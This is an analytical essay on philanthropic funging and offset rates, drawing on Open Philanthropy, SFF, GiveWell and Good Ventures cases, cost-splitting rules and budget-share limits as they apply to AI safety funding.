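The best direct evidence from AI safety is a public exchange in 2024. In a report on its work in 2023, Open Philanthropy said that it wanted more funders to get involved in AI and was working to help them do so. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied with a story about an AI safety project that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant. According to the commenter, Open Philanthropy then learned that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had also promised the project money, and cut its own grant by exactly SFF's amount.

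The commenter later apologized for getting the order of events wrong and posted an account from an anonymous person involved in the project. The project had applied to Open Philanthropy and was in active discussions with it in late 2022 or early 2023. At some point it received $200,000 from SFF. Open Philanthropy then agreed to pay for the lower of the project's budget scenarios minus the full $200,000, which did not break any promise.

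The grantee could understand why Open Philanthropy would pay less because of SFF's money, but was bothered that it had made the deduction without talking to SFF. The deduction left Open Philanthropy with $200,000 more for its own priorities and SFF with nothing extra for its own. The grantee also regretted not explaining that part of SFF's money was unrestricted. Open Philanthropy was funding one specific program, so it may have deducted money that the group could have spent on something else.

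Even this detailed account doesn't establish the offset rate. Suppose the lower budget was $500,000 and the higher one was $700,000. With SFF giving $200,000, Open Philanthropy would have paid the remaining $300,000 of the lower budget. If it would have chosen the lower budget without SFF's money too, it would have paid $500,000, so SFF's grant reduced its grant by $200,000 and the offset rate was 1. If it would have chosen the higher budget without SFF's money, it would have paid $700,000, so its grant fell by $400,000 and the offset rate was 2.

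An Open Philanthropy employee who replied to the original story could not identify the project but agreed that, in general, it is "not good to fully funge" against another grantmaker's money after agreeing to fund something. The employee wanted more context before judging this case and invited the commenter or the grantee to send details privately or through an anonymous form. The employee's principle does not cover the corrected story, in which SFF's money arrived before Open Philanthropy agreed to the grant. The exchange does not show what Open Philanthropy thought about offsets while it was still deciding how much to give.

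The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda described a similar experience in the same discussion. He asked Open Philanthropy for a fixed amount of salary after a grant from FTX fell through. Another funder paid part of it, and Open Philanthropy paid only the rest, which Nanda considered "extremely reasonable". More money would not have led him to work longer, so the offset moved the money to a better use. He never told the other funder about Open Philanthropy's grant. A small fund in that position could believe it had added to a project's budget when it had in effect paid for something else.

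Nanda also suggested that a large funder might cut its grant because it thinks a project is worth supporting at $100,000 but would try to grow too fast with $200,000. He thought such cuts cause harm, because they give grantees a reason to hide their other funding and small funds a reason to avoid any project that Open Philanthropy might support.

Oliver Habryka, who had recommended grants for SFF, called full offsets "quite bad" and described the rule he follows with a funder that has a similar budget. Each funder decides how much the organization should receive in total and pays half of that amount. If both choose $400,000, each pays $200,000. This divides the cost more fairly, but the offset rate is still 1, because either funder would have paid the full $400,000 alone and the organization receives no more money from the two together.

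These accounts show that Open Philanthropy sometimes subtracted the full amount of other funders' grants from its own. We can't infer from them how often this happened, because people have much more reason to speak up when a large funder cuts a grant than when it pays what it had planned.

### What data would measure the offset rate?

Neither grant databases nor FAR.AI's list of funders shows what the large funder would have given if other funders had not, so we can't calculate an offset rate from them.

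The correlation between two funders' grants is a poor measure of offsetting, because both tend to support the groups they think are best. Suppose a large funder wants a strong group to have $500,000 in total and a weaker group to have $150,000. If a small fund gives the strong group $100,000 and the weaker one nothing, the large funder gives them $400,000 and $150,000. The large funder has cut its grant to the strong group by the full $100,000, an offset rate of 1, but in a database its larger grant to the group that the small fund supported would look like crowding-in.

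Grant databases also usually leave out rejected applications and the amount each group requested. Published dates may not show which funder decided first, and Coefficient doesn't publish every grant.

A large funder could measure its own offset rate by recording how much it plans to give each applicant before it learns of another funder's decision, and how much it ends up giving. Because plans also change for other reasons, the funder would need many such records, including some for similar applicants that received no outside money.

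The records would also need to include what the funder expected others to give. If the funder wants a group to have $500,000 and assumes that SFF will contribute $200,000, it may plan to give $300,000 from the start. Its grant then doesn't change when SFF's money arrives, so the measured offset rate is 0 even though the funder deducted all $200,000 in advance. Recording each group's request before and after the small fund's decision would show cases where the group itself asked for less. Following the same groups through their next renewal would show offsets that happen a year late.

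SFF could help with a study like the one on the UK lottery. Its evaluators presumably rate some applicants almost equally, yet only some of them receive money, so researchers could compare what Coefficient later gives to applicants that narrowly succeeded and narrowly failed. They would need the names of the unsuccessful applicants, and the sample would be small. Even with thousands of applications, the UK study could not settle whether grants to its middle group of charities crowded other money out or in. A comparison of a few dozen AI safety groups might distinguish a full offset from none, but probably not a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6.

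## How did GiveWell and Good Ventures divide costs with other donors?

From 2014, GiveWell and Good Ventures faced the problem of offsets in global health and explained their decisions publicly. GiveWell recommends a short list of *top charities* to individual donors, and at the time it also advised Good Ventures on grants to the same charities. In 2014, GiveWell expected Good Ventures to give these charities slightly more than all individual donors combined. Good Ventures could therefore have offset almost any individual's donation by reducing its own grants.

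### Why did Good Ventures announce its grants early?

Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to pay for everything a charity needs. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they can give their own money to another charity instead. Each therefore has a reason to hide their intentions and wait for the other to pay. GiveWell called this the *giver's dilemma* in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). It thought Alice and Bob should tell each other the truth and each pay half.

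Michelle Hutchinson, who commented on the post, thought Alice and Bob could do better than an even split if they had similar values. They could pool what they knew, and then one could fund the charity while the other funded the best remaining option. An even split matters more when they disagree about where the spare money should go.

Individuals do most of their giving in December, so Good Ventures could have waited until January and then topped up each charity to GiveWell's target. Each dollar from other donors would then have reduced Good Ventures' grant by a dollar, an offset rate of 1. A donor who chose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which provides bednets, would in effect have supported GiveWell's whole list. Donors would also have had a reason to delay their gifts or stop reporting them.

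Good Ventures instead announced its grants before the giving season. It based the amounts partly on what GiveWell expected individuals to give, and did not revise them afterwards. GiveWell had guessed that the donors it influenced would give its top four charities $7.5 million between December 2014 and March 2015, excluding Good Ventures and one large gift it already knew about. They gave about $8.7 million. Because Good Ventures had already set its grants, the additional $1.2 million increased the charities' total funding and did not reduce what Good Ventures gave that season.

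### The $1 million gift to SCI

The large gift was for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which supports treatment for parasitic worms. A donor had privately told GiveWell that they planned to give SCI $1 million. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million in total, while the donor put the maximum at $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had fully offset the donor's $1 million, it would have recommended $1 million less from other donors, and SCI would still have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had not told GiveWell about the gift until the season ended, SCI would have received $6.3 million from everyone else plus the donor's $1 million, for a total of $7.3 million. GiveWell chose the midpoint and set its target at $6.8 million.

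| GiveWell's use of the information | SCI's expected total | Gain from the $1 million gift | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deducts the whole gift | $6.3 million | $0 | 1 |
| Deducts half | $6.8 million | $500,000 | 0.5 |
| Deducts nothing | $7.3 million | $1 million | 0 |

The donor agreed that a partial deduction was fair. GiveWell thought that a full deduction would punish the donor for being open, and that no deduction would be unfair to the other people who relied on its advice. But the donor would still have done better by staying silent, so the compromise reduced the incentive for secrecy without removing it.

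David Barry, a reader, suggested weighting each side's preferred maximum by the money it controlled. GiveWell was aiming to direct $3.3 million to SCI, including Good Ventures' grant, so the weighted average would set the target at about $6.77 million, close to what GiveWell chose. However, this method would reward donors for exaggerating, since a donor who wanted SCI to have $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with a $1 million gift. Barry preferred a version that excluded any amount the donor wanted SCI to have beyond what the gift could fund. This gave a target of about $6.5 million, an offset rate of nearly 0.8. GiveWell's rule of adding half the gift is harder to manipulate because it depends only on how much the donor gives.

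Later that month GiveWell offered the same terms to other donors in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma" – part II* (2014). Some people had given it money to distribute among the top charities as it saw fit. If a charity reached its maximum, GiveWell planned to send this money elsewhere, which would offset earlier gifts to that charity. Any donor who disagreed with the maximum could email GiveWell, which would raise it by half the donor's gift. GiveWell expected few people to write in, and at first it announced the offer only in that post, so most donors probably never knew about it.

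GiveWell was reluctant to offset a gift merely because the donor liked a charity more than GiveWell did. It was much more willing to do so when it thought the charity couldn't use more money well. The distinction is useful for any large funder, but a small donor who sees only the smaller grant may not be able to tell which reason was behind it.

### The options in 2015

By November 2015 the top charities could use far more money, and Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared several ways of setting the amount:

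| Option | Good Ventures' grant | Offset rate that season | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging | Whatever gap remains after individuals give | 1 | Individuals have little reason to give |
| Matching | $1 for every $1 from individuals | −1 | Individuals decide how much Good Ventures gives, and to whom |
| Splitting | A fixed share of the gap, announced in advance | 0 | Part of the gap may remain |
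| Full funding | The whole gap, announced in advance | 0, but further gifts do little good | Individuals stop supporting the charities |

GiveWell took the last drawback seriously because it would have stopped recommending any charity that Good Ventures fully funded. It expected individuals to give the top charities tens of millions of dollars that year and thought this support could grow substantially. It also worried that other donors would learn to avoid any cause that Good Ventures entered.

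GiveWell chose to split costs between Good Ventures and other donors, except for the most valuable funding needs. It wanted Good Ventures to cover all of those, at a cost of $24.9 million, whatever the effect on other donors. GiveWell also added up a broader set of needs that were clearly better than giving cash to very poor people and would suit individual donors. Good Ventures' "fair share" of this broader set was 50%, or about $44.4 million, so the whole set came to about $88.8 million. GiveWell recommended that Good Ventures give the larger of the two amounts, which was the $44.4 million.

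GiveWell used Good Ventures' money to fill the needs in order of priority instead of paying half of each. Good Ventures did not offset individuals' gifts that season, but it had already covered the most urgent needs, so those gifts paid for less urgent ones.

The choice of 50% was partly arbitrary, and GiveWell wanted donors to see that. If it had predicted that individuals would cover 30% of the gap and asked Good Ventures for the other 70%, larger donations from individuals would have reduced Good Ventures' share the following year. A figure that clearly didn't come from a forecast was a more believable commitment.

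### An economist's view of splitting

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who also led Open Philanthropy's work, discussed these options with S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali had not come across splitting before but considered it defensible, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016). Good Ventures could commit first without contacting thousands of individual donors, who would then know how much they still had to raise.

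He compared it to a "1/*n* rule", where each of *n* people who can't communicate does 1/*n* of a job. If everyone follows the rule, exactly the whole job gets done. In charity, it is hard to decide what *n* is, since a foundation and a person who gives $50 are not equal partners.

Ali expected funging to work for a year or two, until donors realized that their gifts made no difference. In laboratory games, too, people take time to adjust to new incentives. He also had doubts about matching, partly because it would let individuals' preferences determine where Good Ventures' money went.

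The notes also describe a mixture of splitting and funging. Suppose a charity needs $10 million. Good Ventures pays $5 million, waits to see what individuals give, and then pays half of the remaining gap. It adds $1.5 million if individuals give $2 million, but only $1 million if they give $3 million. Each extra dollar from individuals therefore reduces Good Ventures' contribution by 50 cents, an offset rate of 0.5.

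Another version guarantees that the charity gets at least 80% of what it needs. If individuals give less than $3 million, Good Ventures tops up the total to $8 million. The offset rate is therefore 1 until individual giving reaches $3 million, and 0 after that. An individual can't tell which rate will apply without knowing how much everyone else will give.

Ali's assessment supports the reasoning behind splitting, but it isn't evidence that the policy worked. He knew of no research on this particular problem. The discussion of splitting also treated each giving season separately, the weakness Carl Shulman identified three months later.

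### Did splitting only delay the offset?

GiveWell claimed that its 2015 approach avoided "any reality or appearance" of funging. Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell on Open Philanthropy, disputed this in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*. As in the earlier example of an $800,000 gap, if all unmet needs carry over, Good Ventures saves 50 cents of an individual's dollar the next year, 25 cents the year after, and so on. After three years, the charity has gained only 12.5 cents from that dollar.

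The result is less severe if some needs disappear before anyone meets them. For example, a chance to distribute bednets may pass. Let *x* be the fraction of unmet needs that disappears each year. The individual's dollar then makes next year's gap smaller by 1 − *x*, and Good Ventures saves half of that. Each later saving is (1 − *x*)/2 times the one before. Adding them all up gives an eventual offset rate of (1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*), which leads to the following results:

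| Unmet needs that disappear each year | Eventual offset rate | Charity's lasting gain from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | $0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | $18.18 |
| 25% | 0.60 | $40.00 |
| 50% | 0.33 | $66.67 |
| 100% | 0 | $100.00 |

Short-lived needs don't always prevent a delayed offset. Shulman described charities that spend on their oldest needs first and gain $100 million in new needs every year, each lasting until the next giving season. A funder that pays half the total gives $50 million in the first year. In the second year the total is $150 million, so it gives $75 million, enough to cover the $50 million in needs that were about to expire. Nothing expires in later years either, so an individual's gift only saves the large funder money.

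GiveWell had acknowledged this problem in general terms in 2014, when it admitted that a gift might lead Good Ventures to give the same charity less the following year. It described the connection as indirect and rough, because circumstances changed a lot from year to year and it usually recommended round numbers. A donor it consulted had also said that all donations are fungible in the long run. Shulman calculated that the effect could be large if Good Ventures kept applying the 50% rule to the whole gap.

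One remedy would be for Good Ventures to fund half of only the *new* needs each year, an amount that an individual's gift would not change. Another would be to estimate the delayed offset and make up for it with matching money. Both remedies would give Good Ventures less control over a charity's total budget, and old needs might remain unmet.

Shulman didn't think the offset was necessarily bad. He suspected that Good Ventures might eventually find better uses for its money than bednets, in which case a donor's gift to AMF could do more good by saving Good Ventures money. He objected instead to donors receiving an assurance that might not be true. That objection seems right, although we don't know how large the offset was. Good Ventures abandoned the formula after one year, so the series of $0.50, $0.25 and so on was never completed.

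### Why did the policy change in 2016?

Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, explained the change by saying that Open Philanthropy had become more optimistic about what Good Ventures could achieve by saving its money. This reason had little to do with Shulman's objection. The relevant comparison was the "last dollar", the one Good Ventures would spend when its available capital was nearly exhausted.

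In 2015, Open Philanthropy assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as a cash transfer to a very poor person. GiveWell estimated that its other top charities did three to seven times as much good, though Karnofsky thought this was probably too high. By the end of 2016, he tentatively believed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities.

As a rough illustration, he supposed that there were four independent ways Good Ventures might discover a use for billions of dollars five times as good as the top charities. One was that a cause such as AI safety or pandemic preparedness would need much more money. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Saving the money would then be expected to do about 1.7 times as much good as giving it to the top charities (5 × 34%), even if it achieved nothing in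 the other cases.

This argument pointed toward giving the top charities very little, but Karnofsky recommended $50 million, similar to the year before. His estimate was unstable, and he didn't want charities and other donors to face large swings each time he changed his mind. He still favored splitting as the default for difficult coordination problems, but it no longer determined how much the top charities received.

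From then on, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy based Good Ventures' total support for the top charities on its overall giving and priorities, not on the size of the charities' funding gaps. An individual's gift was therefore less likely to reduce that total, but it could still change which charity received the money. If someone gave to AMF, for example, GiveWell could direct more of Good Ventures' budget to SCI.

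Good Ventures continued to decide its grants before other donors. In 2017 GiveWell expected it to support every top charity and based its advice to individuals on what the charities would still need. It advised most donors to let GiveWell choose, and those who wanted to give directly to send 70% to AMF and 30% to SCI. A donor who lets GiveWell choose would lose little if money moved between charities. Around the same time, GiveWell began to formally estimate its effect on other funders' spending for every charity it recommended. The sums are now much larger, as the 2026 debate over *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* illustrates.

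### Was partial funding unfair to other donors?

Benjamin Ross Hoffman was not satisfied with the 2016 change. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, he argued that Good Ventures should fully fund the top charities if they were the best use of its money and otherwise stop funding them. He saw partial funding as an attempt to make other people pay.

Hoffman's *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism, part 2* describes two positions Good Ventures could take. If its future grants would do more good than the top charities, it should save its money. If they would do less good than the top charities but more than other donors' alternatives, it should give the top charities as little as it can get away with. In the second position, Good Ventures would be treating other donors as opponents, unless their alternatives are worthless. GiveWell, which those donors trusted for advice, would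 be taking Good Ventures' side.

Hoffman compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can gain by exploiting the other but both do better if they keep cooperating. Individual donors had not started withdrawing their money, so he saw no reason for Good Ventures to protect itself in advance. He also argued that Good Ventures' fair share was probably over 80%, given its wealth.

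A higher share from Good Ventures would meet more of the charities' needs immediately but make Shulman's problem worse. If a quarter of unmet needs disappear each year, raising the share from 50% to 80% increases the eventual offset rate from 0.60 to about 0.71.

Karnofsky replied that Open Philanthropy had tried to reach the result that a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible. It had chosen 50% because it expected individual giving to grow. A share based on what individuals currently gave would have rewarded them for giving less. Full funding would also have been hard to reverse, and Open Philanthropy had little time to think about the decision.

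He argued against full funding mainly because he expected individual donors to respond by moving their gifts to much less effective charities. In 2015 he thought the top charities were slightly better than what Good Ventures would spend its last dollar on, so full funding would have made Good Ventures' own money do slightly more good. But he guessed that the loss from individuals moving their gifts would be larger.

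The argument is easier to test with some symbols. Let a dollar do *v* worth of good at the top charities, *w* as Good Ventures' last dollar, and *u* at the charities that individuals would support instead. Suppose full funding gives the top charities *F* more in total and causes individuals to move *D* elsewhere. Good Ventures must then pay an extra *F* + *D*, so the total good changes by:

*F* × (*v* − *w*) + *D* × (*u* − *w*)

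In an example where *v* is 1 and *w* is 0.9, full funding gives the charities $14 million more, and individuals move $30 million to uses worth 0.5 per dollar (*u* = 0.5). The net change is $1.4 million minus $12 million, a loss equal to the value of $10.6 million at a top charity. If the individuals' alternatives are as good as the top charities, the result is a gain of $4.4 million instead. With the other numbers unchanged, full funding is worthwhile when *u* is above about 0.85.

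Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy had a good idea of what most of these donors would do otherwise, but he gave no figures in his reply. A later critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he might be too pessimistic. GiveWell could recommend new charities once the old ones had enough money, and donors who trusted its research might follow. Some donors could look for new projects that Good Ventures had missed. Nobody appears to have tested how donors would have reacted, so Karnofsky's claim remains a plausible guess.

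Hoffman also objected that partial funding misled donors. He thought they would infer from Good Ventures' support that it considered the top charities among the best uses of its money, and from the unfilled gap that there wasn't enough money to fill it. Hoffman didn't accuse anyone of intending to deceive, but he proposed refunds for donors who felt misled. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had openly explained why the gap existed. He also doubted that most donors based their decisions on Open Philanthropy's opinion, or had even heard of it.

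GiveWell's openness is a good answer to the charge that it hid its reasons, at least for people who read its blog. But it doesn't answer Shulman's narrower point, because GiveWell had also told those readers that Good Ventures would not offset their gifts.

Hoffman suggested that Good Ventures could promise full funding without paying it all upfront. It could watch what others gave and fill the gaps, or deduct any excess the following year. This would keep the charities fully funded, but it is the same as the funging option from 2015. A commenter on his post pointed out that if two donors like the same charity but have different second choices, cooperation would mean that both help pay for it.

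### How much of this applies to AI safety?

The 50% rule was meant for cases with many donors whom nobody could negotiate with. GiveWell said it could often agree on a fair split with another major donor by talking openly. AI safety has only a few sizable funders, and they can contact one another, so the SCI compromise is a closer precedent than the 50% rule. If Open Philanthropy had followed that compromise in the dispute over SFF's $200,000 grant, it would have deducted $100,000 instead of the full amount. Funders can also agree to split costs in proportion to their budgets.

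Splitting a funding gap requires a reasonably reliable estimate of its size. GiveWell had studied its top charities for years, and those charities could describe what another million dollars would buy. A new AI safety group may not know whether it will have three employees next year or ten. If a large funder promises to pay half of whatever the group needs, the group has a reason to present a more ambitious budget. AI safety also has no single giving season, so even an early announcement for one group may come after another funder has already decided.

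The delayed offset could be smaller for young groups. If a researcher takes another job because a grant didn't arrive in time, the group can't hire that person with next year's money. Early funding may also help a group grow, so it can use more money the following year. A reader made this point to Shulman, who agreed and said he had treated growth as one factor in how quickly unmet needs disappear. Money that a group puts into its reserves doesn't have this advantage.

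Karnofsky's argument against full funding is weaker in AI safety. He worried that individuals would leave the top charities for something much worse. When a large funder fully funds an AI safety project, a small fund usually moves its money to another AI safety project. In the formula above, *u* could be close to *w* or even higher, especially if the small fund is good at finding projects the large funder has missed. Coefficient Giving might disagree about the value of those projects, but it can't assume the money will be wasted.

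Hoffman's concern about attention applies more directly. He knew of several people who had avoided investigating a possible grant because they thought Open Philanthropy was already looking at it. He asked it to publish lists of investigations that were planned, in progress or abandoned. Karnofsky declined, partly because potential grantees might rely on money that never came. He encouraged people to ask privately instead. A private answer helps a fund that already has a project in mind, but it doesn't tell other funds which areas Open Philanthropy has stopped considering.

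A staff member explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that Open Philanthropy's policy of splitting costs with other donors applied only to GiveWell's top charities. For other organizations, Open Philanthropy decided case by case. It often avoided supplying too much of an organization's budget, but otherwise it generally filled the gaps it thought were important.

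## Why does the largest funder avoid being most of an organization's budget?

In a 2021 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Holden Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy was "nervous" about paying more than half of an organization's budget. He said it still did so for many organizations connected with effective altruism, and its share was sometimes 95%. He was rejecting some donors' belief that Open Philanthropy refused to go above half, and that every dollar they gave would therefore bring in another.

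Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy sometimes made "fair-share calculations". It estimated how much money all *longtermist* funders (those focused on the long-term future) had available for a certain kind of organization, and what fraction of that money was its own. It then paid that fraction of the cost. The fraction was often closer to two thirds than to half, but he thought it might fall a lot in the future.

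These remarks were about the funder's own preferences, but in October 2025 Coefficient Giving described grantees that preferred it to provide only a minority of their budgets. It did not name them or give their exact limits, but said it had occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

The effect of an outside donor's gift depends partly on whether the funder or the grantee wants to limit the funder's share of the budget. A funder can waive its own limit for a group it values highly. If the limit is the grantee's, the funder may be ready to give more money that the grantee will accept only after raising more elsewhere. An outside donor's gift is then more likely to bring in extra money from the funder.

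### What is the limit for?

GiveWell faced this question as a grantee in 2013, when Good Ventures was willing to pay for much of its growth. *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (GiveWell, 2013) explains that if GiveWell depended too heavily on Good Ventures, a disagreement could force it to shrink suddenly, and this risk would make it hard to stay independent. GiveWell also hoped to advise many donors, and raising money from individuals gave it a reason to serve them and made it look less like a service for one foundation.

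GiveWell planned to work out what it would spend if it had no relationship with Good Ventures, and to raise about 80% of that amount from other donors. Good Ventures could pay for temporary extras, such as research by consultants, because GiveWell could stop them if the relationship ended.

A reader suggested that Good Ventures could instead guarantee GiveWell a fixed amount of money for some years after a split. The two organizations had already discussed this. GiveWell thought it would partly solve the problem of survival, but would do nothing for accountability and would cost Good Ventures much more.

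Karnofsky gave similar reasons from the funder's side in 2021. He said that a group with no other supporters worries about upsetting Open Philanthropy and doesn't have to answer to anyone else. In an earlier interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said that if people were afraid to criticize him, he might do the wrong thing and never find out.

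Robert Wiblin, who conducted both interviews, thought organizations should almost never agree to depend on one funder, because the funder would in effect become their manager while probably knowing much less about their work than they did. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, where Wiblin worked.

Two further reasons for a limit are that a policy group's donors affect its credibility, as Coefficient has pointed out, and that a funder can reasonably ask other donors who value a group's work to pay part of its costs.

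These reasons suggest different limits. If the large funder left, the other donors would have to give 25% more to replace 20% of the budget, twice as much to replace 50%, and five times as much to replace 80%. A 50% limit therefore gives only modest protection to the organization's survival. Fairness would allow a funder with two thirds of the available money to pay two thirds of the cost. A policy group may care more about who its donors are than about how much each one gives.

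Hoffman raised a related objection to GiveWell's reasoning about its top charities. He doubted that the argument from independence applied equally to all of them, because their funding situations differed.

### How does the implicit match work?

Suppose a large funder will supply at most a share *s* of a group's budget, and other donors give *E*. The large funder's grant *G* can't be more than *s* times the total:

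*G* ≤ *s* × (*E* + *G*)

Moving the terms with *G* to one side gives the largest grant it can make:

*G* ≤ *E* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

If the large funder wants to give more than this, the limit is *binding*, meaning that it determines the size of the grant. Each extra dollar from another donor then allows the large funder to give *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars more. For example, if the limit is two thirds and other donors give $400,000, the large funder can give $800,000. If a small fund then adds $100,000, the large funder can give $1 million.

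Under a binding limit, the offset rate is −*s*/(1 − *s*), so by the earlier formula, a small fund's dollar is worth (*v* − *s* × *w*)/(1 − *s*), where *v* is the value of a dollar at the group and *w* is its value in the large funder's marginal grant. The table again sets *w* to 1.

| Limit | Extra from the large funder per outside dollar | Group's total gain | Value per outside dollar if *v* = 1.5 | Value per outside dollar if *v* = 0.8 |
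|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 | $2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Two thirds | $2 | $3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 80% | $4 | $5 | 3.5 | 0 |

A higher limit makes the match larger, but it also increases the loss from choosing the wrong group. At 80%, a dollar given to the worse group achieves nothing overall, because the group's extra $5 does 4.0 units of good and the large funder's $4 would have done the same amount elsewhere.

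Coefficient's estimate that one outside dollar unlocks about one dollar of its own funding is consistent with a limit of 50% of an organization's budget. With a limit of 40%, an outside dollar would unlock only about 67 cents.

The match also works in reverse. If a group at an 80% limit loses $100,000 from another donor, the large funder must cut its grant by $400,000 to stay within the limit. A strict limit protects the group against losing its largest funder but makes it more vulnerable to losing a small one. The large funder could avoid this by waiving the limit when another donor leaves.

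### When is there no match?

An outside gift doesn't lead the large funder to add a matching amount when something other than the limit determines the size of its grant. Suppose the limit is 50% of a group's budget and the large funder thinks the group should have no more than $1.2 million in total. If others give $500,000, the large funder also gives $500,000. If they give $600,000, it gives $600,000, and the group reaches $1.2 million. If they give $700,000, it needs to give only $500,000.

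If a small fund raises an organization's outside support from $500,000 to $600,000, the large funder matches the full increase. If the small fund then gives another $100,000, the large funder cuts its own grant by the same amount. If the small fund instead gives the whole $200,000 at once, the large funder's grant stays at $500,000, as if it had not reacted.

Open Philanthropy once published a rule that could have had each of these effects. In a write-up of its grant to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected to recommend another grant at the beginning of 2018, equal to the smallest of these amounts:

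- $1.25 million
- the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- the amount it needed to have $3.75 million in its bank account

The second condition works like a 50% limit. To see how the rule treats an extra gift, suppose 80,000 Hours saves all of the year's outside donations and would have $900,000 in the bank without them.

| Raised from other donors | Needed to reach $3.75 million | Open Philanthropy's grant | Offset rate on the next dollar |
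|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.85 million | $1 million | −1 |
| $1.4 million | $1.45 million | $1.25 million | 0 |
| $1.8 million | $1.05 million | $1.05 million | 1 |

80,000 Hours had raised about $1 million in the year to February 2017, so the 50% limit could well have been binding. Even so, a donor who knew the rule but not the charity's bank balance couldn't have been sure that their gift would be matched.

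The large funder must also have the money to match an outside gift. In 2018, money was not the main obstacle for Open Philanthropy as a whole. According to *Update on Partnerships with External Donors* (Karnofsky 2018), it was recommending fewer grants than Good Ventures' founders eventually wanted to fund each year, and it was not making a major effort to find other donors. But some of its programs had a maximum annual budget. A program that has reached its maximum can match an outside gift only by cutting another grant or getting a larger budget.

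Grantees may also change their own limits, as GiveWell did in *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015). GiveWell kept its 20% cap on money from Good Ventures for its work on top charities but allowed Good Ventures to pay 50% of the costs of Open Philanthropy, which was then part of GiveWell. Each kind of work made up about half of GiveWell's expenses, so the overall limit rose to about 35%. Good Ventures had provided $240,000 in 2014, not counting office space and a separate research grant. GiveWell planned to request about $1.2 million in 2015, according to its *Attachment E Plan for GV funding request*.

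### Why did Karnofsky put the match below one to one?

Karnofsky said in 2021 that outside donations had "some kind of multiplier", but he didn't think it was one to one, and he gave no calculation. He had said earlier that Open Philanthropy often provided more than 50% of a group's budget, which is the most likely reason for his doubt. If it is willing to do that for a good group, it may give the same amount whether or not another donor contributes.

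Suppose a small fund makes ten equal grants to groups that Open Philanthropy also supports. For five of them, a 50% limit is binding, so Open Philanthropy gives one more dollar for each dollar from the fund. It doesn't react to three of the grants, and for the other two it gives one dollar less for each dollar from the fund. The average match is then $0.50 − $0.20, or $0.30 per dollar. These numbers are invented, but they show how the average match can be much smaller than one-to-one even when some groups get a full match.

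If two thirds of a group's budget were a binding limit, Open Philanthropy would match each dollar from other donors with $2. The calculation that Karnofsky described is closer to splitting. Say Open Philanthropy has $200 million of the $300 million available for a kind of work, and a group needs $900,000. Open Philanthropy's fair share is $600,000. If a small fund gives the group $100,000, the fair share and the group's need stay the same, so Open Philanthropy still pays $600,000. The offset rate is 0, at least for that year, and the small fund's grant doesn't bring in an extra $200,000 from Open Philanthropy.

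A small fund that hopes for a match should therefore ask the grantee whether it is turning down money to stay within a limit, and ask the large funder whether it would give more if other donors did. The small fund should count on a match only if both answer yes.

### What does a limit cost?

A group that can't raise much from other donors has to stay small. Suppose it could spend $1 million well but has raised only $100,000 from others. If the largest funder limits its share to 50% of the group's budget, that budget can't exceed $200,000. Even with a limit of 80%, it can't exceed $500,000.

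Good groups can depend on one large funder because their work is hard for outsiders to judge. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researches how to make advanced AI safe. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support*, the funder had trouble evaluating the technical quality of MIRI's research in 2016, and became more willing to fund it partly after a respected machine learning researcher gave some of the work a very positive review. Most small donors have fewer advisers. Under a strict limit on its share of a group's budget, the large funder can act on its own research only as far as these donors are willing to give.

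Fundraising also takes up leaders' time, which can be more than a tenth of the year if a director spends six weeks finding a second source of money. In the 2021 interview, Karnofsky said there was a lot of longtermist money but a shortage of people who could run great projects. A limit makes that shortage worse if those people have to raise money that Open Philanthropy already has. Their time may still be well spent if the new donors keep giving for years, but it is harder to justify if the group must find new ones every year.

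A group that limits how much of its budget can come from one donor may have to give money away. In 2015, GiveWell planned to cap each individual donor's support for its operations at 10% of its total expenses. One past donation exceeded the cap, so GiveWell expected to grant about $250,000 of its unrestricted funds to others. A small research group could rarely afford to do the same.

### Do well-known grantees stay under 50%?

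The best general evidence that 50% was not a firm limit is Karnofsky's statement that Open Philanthropy supplied more than half of many organizations' budgets. Grant records alone can't confirm this, because they list what a funder gave but usually not the recipient's total budget. There is enough information to roughly estimate Open Philanthropy's share for 80,000 Hours and MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours was $1.125 million. If other donors had again given about $1 million, Open Philanthropy would have supplied about 53% of the charity's income that year. 80,000 Hours planned to save a substantial part of the grant for the second year, so Open Philanthropy's share of first-year spending was probably lower.

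Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. In 2017, it gave $3.75 million over three years and said it aimed to support about half of MIRI's annual budget. In February 2019, it added $2.65 million over two years.

Open Philanthropy set the 2019 grant through a new process. MIRI (2019) quotes it as saying that a committee of staff and outside advisers would vote on the size of grants to several of its largest grantees in effective altruism, and that it would average their votes. The members may have considered how much of each grantee's budget Open Philanthropy was supplying, but an outside donor couldn't have predicted a match from the average of their votes.

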